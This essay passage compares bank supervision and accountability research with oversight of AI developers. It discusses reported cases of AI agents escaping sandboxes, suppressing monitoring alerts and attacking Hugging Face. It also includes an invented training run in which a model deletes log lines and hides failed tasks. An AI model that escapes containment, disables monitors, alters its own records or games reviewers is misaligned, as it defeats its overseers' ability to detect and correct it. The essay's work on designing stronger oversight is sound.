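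OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) limits examiners to two grounds for issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct. The first is that the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. The second is a violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations. For the agencies to call a practice "unsafe or unsound", which can lead to an enforcement order, future harm has to be likely.

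Examiners can still comment on a weak policy, but they must not treat the comment like a formal finding. They can make a formal finding if the weakness itself meets the standard. The agencies give the example of computer systems that a bank no longer updates, because attackers often exploit these and the damage can be large.

Some commenters on the draft objected that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisors' experience. They cited no study for this, so neither side offered much evidence. The agencies also argued that their standard could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates, because throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding about the exposure.

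That is probably true, but it does not address Barr's criticism, since supervisors in 2022 were already free to issue such a finding. The new regulation also would not have covered the bank, because the Federal Reserve supervised it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Fed did not join the regulation and instead adopted comparable standards through guidance, which it can change more easily than a regulation.

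Other critics worried about dangers that are improbable but severe. Suppose a careless practice gives a bank a 1 percent chance of collapse each year. Over thirty years, the chance of collapse is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). The agencies refused to fix either a probability or a period. They wrote that the right period depends partly on how large the harm could be, which leaves an examiner room to act on such a risk and the bank just as much room to argue against it.

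Under these rules, an American examiner would have struggled to show that badly closed audit problems threatened Commonwealth Bank's finances, because the bank was highly profitable. Its breaches of money-laundering law would have justified a finding, but only after they had happened.

### What closer supervision does

Two studies suggest that supervisors make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that got different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each of the Fed's regional districts, so a bank near the top of one district can get more attention than a similar bank that ranks lower in another. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they were no less profitable.

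John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and the number of examinations fell. Institutions in that region then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The decision to move the office was unrelated to the risks those institutions later took, so the loss of examiners is a convincing explanation for the difference.

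Neither study separates time spent on procedures from time spent on financial risk. Their results are a warning against reducing supervision overall, which the new American rules could do if examiners write fewer findings and don't use the time saved for other supervision. If examiners spend that time working out what a bank could lose, the studies give no reason to expect harm.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

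Supervisors also affect how people think before they decide. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that people thought hardest and most self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and asked how they had reached the decision. People who expected to answer only for the result were more likely to defend a choice they had already made.

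In these experiments, people held accountable for process had to explain their reasoning to another person. Filling in a form is a different task, so the findings do not support having supervisors check only that the form is complete.

Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga later qualified this finding in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011). They asked people to make predictions from several clues. Having to explain their reasoning helped people when each clue added separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as it often does in a complicated system.

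Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran a much longer test, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

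The forecasters could improve because they kept finding out whether they had been right. A reviewer who sorts security alerts gets similar feedback, so a company can reasonably score them on accuracy. Someone who decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe may never learn the answer, so a supervisor will have to examine their reasoning instead.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

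(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a disaster, the 95 percent upper limit is therefore 3/300, or 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but supervisors cannot tell that from the record alone.

Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight. Some NASA managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000, but they would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support that figure. The program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles with their crews.

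AI developers have even less evidence to learn from. A company that releases a major new model about every 110 days would need about 90 years to release 300. Each model also differs from the last, so releases are not repeated trials of the same thing. A supervisor who waits for results will learn very little before the first catastrophe.

A supervisor can learn more from failures that happen often enough to count. Suppose an AI agent can cause serious damage only if it escapes its sandbox, the monitor misses it, and the staff mishandle whatever other warning they get. If the company tests each of these safeguards 60 times without a failure, the upper limit on each one's failure rate is 5 percent. Multiplying the three limits gives 1 in 8,000. Reaching the same figure by testing the whole system would take about 24,000 clean trials, instead of 180 drills. The combined figure is also cautious,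 because it is based on every safeguard being as weak as its clean record allows.

But the calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and an agent may be able to defeat two at once. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit refers to OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. For such an agent, the chance that the monitor misses the escape could be close to 100 percent, whatever the separate drills found. Some drills should therefore use an agent that tries to get past all the safeguards together.

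People can game these measures as well. If managers lose bonuses over near misses, their staff will report fewer. A team that knows the date of a drill can prepare for it, as a factory can for an inspection. Drills also get easier with repetition, so a good score may show only that everyone remembers the answer.

### OpenAI's replay

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published an account of its expanded monitoring system and of a test that replayed the agents' recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. In July, the agents needed more than 30 further hours to breach Hugging Face's systems, so staff would have had time to stop them.

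OpenAI's replay is better evidence than a policy requiring monitors, because it tested a safeguard against a real attack. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what the attack looked like. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that nobody has published an independent check, and that OpenAI had no monitors for this kind of behaviour running in the tests where the attack began. That missing coverage was the most basic gap in July, and a replay with the monitors switched on cannot show whether another such gap exists.

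Real agents might notice the monitor and change their behaviour, which a recording cannot do. The replay result also omits the system's false alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour would have passed the same test, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

A replay also cannot show what people would have done with the alert. When the agents crashed an internal server in July, OpenAI's security staff locked the server down without understanding how much was going on. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company's admission that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

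The September escape is stronger evidence on this point because it was live. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic shut-off failed, so the quick human response mattered. But this is one incident, and it happened when the company was already on guard.

OpenAI could learn more from such tests if an outsider chose the recordings. The outsider would mix incidents the monitoring team had never seen into thousands of hours of ordinary work, then count the misses and false alarms. Staff on a normal shift would receive some of the alerts without knowing they came from a drill.

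The system already includes a check that helps measure what it misses. According to Diario TI, the first monitors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity they do not flag to a reviewer model. If that model examined 30,000 such items and found nothing wrong, the upper limit for missed misbehaviour under the 3/*n* rule would be 1 in 10,000, assuming the reviewer model would recognise misbehaviour. People should check some of the same items, in case the monitors and the reviewer model miss the same things.

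### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

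OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta sued after a bad result, but his case is about the safeguards that came before it. To decide whether the attack was foreseeable, a court would have to look at what OpenAI knew by early July, including employees' warnings and earlier incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that the company's models had reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

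The same article reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The company reported these cases itself, and nobody has separately confirmed that they were cyberattacks. A high count could mean that OpenAI contains its agents badly or that it looks for escapes more carefully than other companies do. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many agents it ran and for how long. A company whose reports are cited in a lawsuit against it may also look less hard for further incidents, unless the law counts prompt reporting in its favour.

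The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court order he is seeking could matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the order would likely require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI could comply with such an order by installing a monitor that works badly. It would be harder to comply without an effective monitor if the order required the monitor to catch a stated share of staged escapes chosen by someone outside the company.

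### Finding out which signs predict trouble

Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC will review the findings still outstanding from its old system and either convert them into the new kind or close them. This could help researchers test whether weak governance predicts trouble at banks. They could compare banks whose governance findings the FDIC closed with banks of similar size and financial risk that had no such findings. If the banks with closed findings later lost more money or failed more often, weak governance would be an early sign of trouble that examiners are told to play down under the new rules. The FDIC will presumably close the least serious findings, so a small difference would not show that the more serious ones are unimportant.

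The agencies could also keep a dated list of the weaknesses that examiners now raise only as comments. Within a few years, they could count how many had led to losses.

AI developers would have to pool their records, because one company has too few serious incidents. At the start of each quarter, each developer would give an outside body the same set of figures. These could include the share of required tests completed, the share of staged escapes its monitors caught, staff response time and the number of known faults past their repair date. The same body would later decide which incidents had been serious, without looking at the figures, and would adjust for how much work each company's agents had done.

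If the share of completed tests predicted serious incidents as well as the other figures did, supervisors could just check procedures, which would be much easier. If overdue repairs predicted incidents best, supervisors should start with known problems that nobody has fixed, of which the Commonwealth Bank panel found many. The outside body would need to keep checking how well each figure predicts incidents, since companies will work to improve whichever figure supervisors choose. If monitors caught more staged escapes each year but serious incidents stayed as common as before, the developers would probably have learned to pass the drill.

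## Putting the designs together at an AI developer

Banks and nuclear operators had years to work out their reviews, and their systems changed slowly. An AI developer would have to apply all five designs to a product that changes every few weeks.

### What a developer lacks

Nobody can calculate what a new AI model will be able to do the way a nuclear engineer can calculate from known physics what a reactor will do if a pump stops. People have to test the model, and they may not find everything. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of the same model. Few people can design such tests well, and many of them already work for the developers. Gomez and colleagues warn that if a company recruits auditors from its own technical or safety teams without a waiting period, they may check controls they recently helped design.

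AI developers also tend to pay staff, including model reviewers, partly in shares. If a reviewer holds $2 million of shares and a delay would cut the company's value by 1 percent, holding up the release would cost her $20,000. If the release caused a catastrophe, she could lose at most the $2 million, and other people would bear the rest of the harm. The company could pay its reviewers in cash, or have them sell their shares before taking the job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for outside assessors, but the company's own reviewers probably have more money at stake.

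The AI industry has few past accidents to learn from, and a rival may release a competing model before a reviewer finishes reading the file.

### A release every 35 days

Anthropic announced models on June 9, July 24, September 1 and September 22, 2026. The gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days, so the average was

(45 + 39 + 21) / 3 = 35 days.

Including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic announced on September 28, would lower the average to about 28 days. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of 110 days between major releases, from a 2024 source. Some of Anthropic's announcements were probably upgrades that a count of major releases would leave out.

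The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. A review of that length starting on June 9 would have ended on September 9, by which time Anthropic had announced two more models. If releases are 35 days apart, Anthropic could still have every model reviewed this way by using three teams in parallel. But newer models would already have superseded each model by the time its review was finished. Starting before the release would help only if the team could begin during training, and the finished model might behave differently from the version reviewed.

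Gomez and colleagues describe a faster kind of audit that gives only limited assurance, but it takes six to eight weeks, which is still longer than the average gap.

### Keeping up with the models

A developer could review its models continuously, with software that tests safeguards and reports problems almost at once. European Union guidelines already require companies to assess the most serious risks continuously throughout a model's life, starting with the large training run. The guidelines say this may include more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions.

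Continuous checks work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a monitor is switched on. In July, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An automatic check could have shown that the monitor was missing, but somebody had to decide that the model needed one. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors, so a team in a hurry has a reason to decide that a model doesn't need it.

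Another approach is to review a model whenever it changes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who must meet European and Californian rules. A company that followed it would run lighter tests after each doubling of a model's effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better methods. It would also run them after each later phase of training and before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. The rule about tools would have caught the invented developer's first mistake, which was testing a model that could only write text.

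The doubling rule leaves a large gap, because as much as half of the training can come after the last doubling. Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises a model's success rate at a dangerous task by 5 percent, no single update looks important, but together they raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Reviewers should therefore compare a model with the last fully reviewed version, which may be several releases old. Someone also has to decide whether a change is big enough to count, and the managers at Texas City got around a similar rule by calling their new vent stack a replacement in kind.

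The developer could instead release models less often. A gap of 105 days between releases would give outsiders three months to review each model and the company two weeks to act on the findings. At that pace, it would release three or four models a year rather than about ten. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September suggests that a large developer can tolerate some delay.

Slower releases do not reduce the risk from models that are dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI's were in July. They could increase it, since staff would spend longer using strong models that no outsider had reviewed. Each new model would also differ more from the last, which makes it harder to review only the changes. And a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors.

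A long outside review is still worth having if it focuses on what stays the same between models. For example, a team with three months could study how the company investigates alerts, and its conclusions would probably still hold after the next two releases. The company would rely on continuous checks and reviews of changes to assess the models themselves.

### AI agents as reviewers

No developer can hire enough people to review everything its agents do, so AI systems now do much of the reviewing. Business Today reports that OpenAI uses reviewer models to examine other models' reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then go through a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

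An AI reviewer owns no shares and has no past approvals to defend, and the company can have it reread last year's files in an afternoon. But if the company trained both the reviewer and the model under review, the two may have the same blind spots, and the second opinion would then add little. The model under review also writes much of the text that the reviewer reads, so training may teach it to write whatever passes review. OpenAI's risk tiers include a model that can insert flaws that survive expert review and can exploit gaps in monitoring.

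People remain responsible for the alerts, and there may be too many. Suppose agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, of which 10 contain something dangerous. An AI reviewer that catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others will send people about 509 alerts, more than 98 percent of them false. One person would have less than a minute for each in an eight-hour day. Human oversight has become paper compliance if the records show that staff close most alerts within seconds.

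A developer can test the whole arrangement with planted incidents, as it would test a monitor. It could also run a sample of transcripts through a second reviewer built by another company, and look closely at the cases where the two reviewers disagree. Sending transcripts to a competitor would give away secrets, but the developer could run an openly available model on its own computers.

An AI agent should not answer a dissent, because the duty to answer is meant to make a person with the power to change the decision read the objection.

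### What the law asks of internal governance

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the code's commitments covers responsibility for risk. As METR's template describes it, a company assigns people to oversee risk, own it, support the work and provide assurance, much as in the three lines model. The company also gives them enough resources and promotes a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

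This comes closer to risk judgment than most laws do. Its effect depends on what a company does with the answers. If a survey found that staff on one team were afraid to object, an inspector could ask what had happened on that team since. If the company could show only that it ran the survey, it would have met the requirement only formally.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out. A breach can cost up to $1 million. The state holds each company to the promises it writes, so a company that promises an independent challenge to every training run takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate review."

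Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, to resemble California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline means that someone has to be able to recognise an incident before the facts are clear. Illinois has turned to audits. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will be of little help if the framework promises little, so the value of an audit law depends on whether auditors may also say that a safeguard does not work.

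METR put its template in the public domain, so any developer can copy it, but METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template leaves some blanks, including one where the company must justify the points at which it tests its models. Filling in that blank properly takes some thought, but a company can instead write two sentences that sound reasonable.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

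OpenAI (2026) published its framework on May 28 to explain how its practices align with the new laws. The framework has one requirement that could produce real judgment. When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. This record is close to a short safety case with its defeaters listed. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe.

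Other parts of the framework require less. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and the written justification draws on them "as available and appropriate." The legal department decides which changes to the framework are needed and oversees them, and legal and compliance reviews check that risk staff follow it. The framework has no section on risk culture or on how staff can disagree with a decision, although employees can report incidents. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks, but the framework does not explain how they could stop a training run in the United States.

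Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. METR's template contains the same exemption. Between June 9 and September 22, Anthropic's next model release was at most 30 days away on 81 of the 105 days. A company releasing models at that pace could therefore skip most of these checks. The new model would get its own report, but customers might keep using the old model.

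The events of July show how little the framework governed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had listed running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default as one of its security measures. About six weeks later, its agents got out of a sandbox. The framework also correctly stated that a test shows only the least a model can do, yet the company underestimated the model and left it unmonitored. In OpenAI's defence, the framework mainly covers models it has released, and internal use only in some cases. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy laws that also mainly cover released models.

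California's lawsuit may push companies towards vaguer documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on this. But if a description of safety practices can become evidence of deception, the lawyers who oversee the next version will want it to be less specific. Michael Power's account of defensive paperwork predicts the same thing.

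Regulators could reduce this problem by focusing more on the private justifications than on the public framework. They could ask for several and check whether the listed conditions were specific enough for staff to notice when one came true. "Unless circumstances materially change" would be too vague, whereas "unless a model reaches the internet from its sandbox" would be specific enough and would have forced OpenAI to reconsider in July. Bonta also blames an internal culture that, as quoted by ITPro, "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." A court can order a company to install monitors more easily than to change its culture, so the records of decisions like these may be the best evidence of whether the culture has changed.

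### A warning sign in a training run

The invented developer is 40 days into a 70-day run of reinforcement learning when a monitor flags gaps in the timestamps of the log that records the model's commands. The model had deleted lines from the log in 3 of 2,000 sampled attempts at programming tasks. The run pauses automatically. Sales staff have promised customers the finished model in eight weeks, and the company has to decide whether to resume.

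The head of the training team wants to continue, so she has to write the safety case, as OpenAI's September guidelines would also require. She claims only that the model can do no damage outside its sandbox during the next ten days of training. She found that the scoring software gave extra marks for tidy logs, which probably led the model to delete lines, and her team has fixed the scoring. A sample of 2,000 attempts from a week earlier contained no deletions, so she thinks the behavior is probably new and easy to reverse. The monitor also caught 58 of 60 deletions that her team staged. A safety case that lists no results that would keep the run stopped was probably written to support a decision already made, so she lists them, including any attempt to reach the internet.

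The challenger works outside the training team, is paid in cash, reports to the board's risk committee and can hold the run. The team has to give him the case, the logs and saved copies of the model. He points out that the clean sample is weaker evidence than she thinks. If the model had been deleting lines at the same rate all along, there was still about a 5 percent chance of finding no deletions in 2,000 attempts (0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). He asks for 20,000 attempts from each of two copies. The week-old copy deletes lines in 2 attempts and the current one in 31, so the behavior began earlier than the team believed, and training has made it about fifteen times as common. He holds the run until the team can explain what other behaviors might have become more common in the same way. If his comments had changed only the wording of the case and not the plan, or if he had received the file an hour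 before the meeting, his review would have been paper compliance.

The company also brings in a specialist who has never reviewed one of its runs. Before reading the case, she lists the ways the run could go wrong, and then asks how the monitor tracks what the model did. The monitor reads the log, so it would miss a model that deleted lines without leaving gaps in the timestamps. Every count so far includes only deletions that left gaps, as the 60 staged deletions also did. The experienced staff had worked with this log for years and no longer thought about it. At her suggestion, engineers start copying each line immediately to storage that the model cannot alter, a precaution that The Indian Express lists among OpenAI's proposals. They repeat the test on the current copy and find 47 deletions, about 50% more than before. The warning sign at this step is a new reviewer who gets her predecessor's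 summary instead of the evidence and agrees with it the same afternoon.

An engineer who maintains the sandbox has no part in the review, but she files a dissent from the plan under her own name. She thinks the repaired scoring will teach the model to leave the log alone without removing a broader habit of hiding its mistakes, and she wants to go back to the copy saved on day 20. The head of research, who makes the decision, has two working days to answer her, and the run cannot resume until he does.

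He refuses to go back, because the run would lose 20 days of training and the sandbox has held up under attack, but he accepts a test she proposes. After ten more days, staff will give the model tasks it cannot complete and count how often it hides the failure. If it does so more often than the day-20 copy, the run will go back. She could appeal to the board committee but decides not to. If he had replied only that the company took her concern seriously and had considered it carefully, that would have been a strong sign that nobody had considered it, because the same reply could be given to any objection.

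The run resumes after six days. The model passes the engineer's test ten days later, and the company releases it a week late.

Six months after the decision, an outside reviewer picks the case from a list of every run the company has paused. She tests the released model before opening the file. On impossible tasks that take several hours, the model hides its failure 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the previous model. The ten-day test had used only short tasks, so the engineer was at least partly right. She then finds that two of the runs in progress are using the old log again, because copying every line slowed them down. The company's records show the problem as closed, so a review that only checked that every action had a completion date would have found nothing wrong.

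### What each design needs from the others

The table shows what would probably have happened if the company had left out one of the designs.

| Design left out | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Safety case | The team presents the repaired scoring as the solution, and nobody has to state a claim that others can attack |
| Challenge function | The team relies on its clean sample of 2,000 attempts and resumes the next day |
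| Fresh reviewer | The monitor keeps reading a log that the model can alter |
| Protected dissent | Nobody tests whether the model hides failures, and the later reviewer has less reason to look |
| Outcome-focused review | The company believes it has solved the problem, and the old log stays in use |

Some of these designs are almost useless alone. The outside reviewer could judge the decision fairly because the safety case and the dissent recorded what people had expected. Without those records, she would have known that the model sometimes hides failures, but not whether anyone should have foreseen it. The engineer needs the later review because if nobody checks whether she was right, she and her colleagues will learn only that the head of research turned her down. The specialist's question about the log would have had no effect without a challenger who could keep the run stopped while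 engineers changed it.

The review took six days, about a sixth of a 35-day gap between releases, so the company cannot review every alert this way. It should decide in advance which alerts start the full process, and include any sign that a model has interfered with its own records. Otherwise the training team will decide under pressure whether an alert is serious enough, and the serious alerts it dismisses will never reach a reviewer.

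All five designs could also fail at once if they depended on the same person. If the head of research chose the challenger, the specialist and the outside reviewer, and set their pay, each of them would have a reason to go easy on a run that he wanted to continue, even if he never asked them to. The board, or someone else with no stake in the release date, should make at least some of those appointments.
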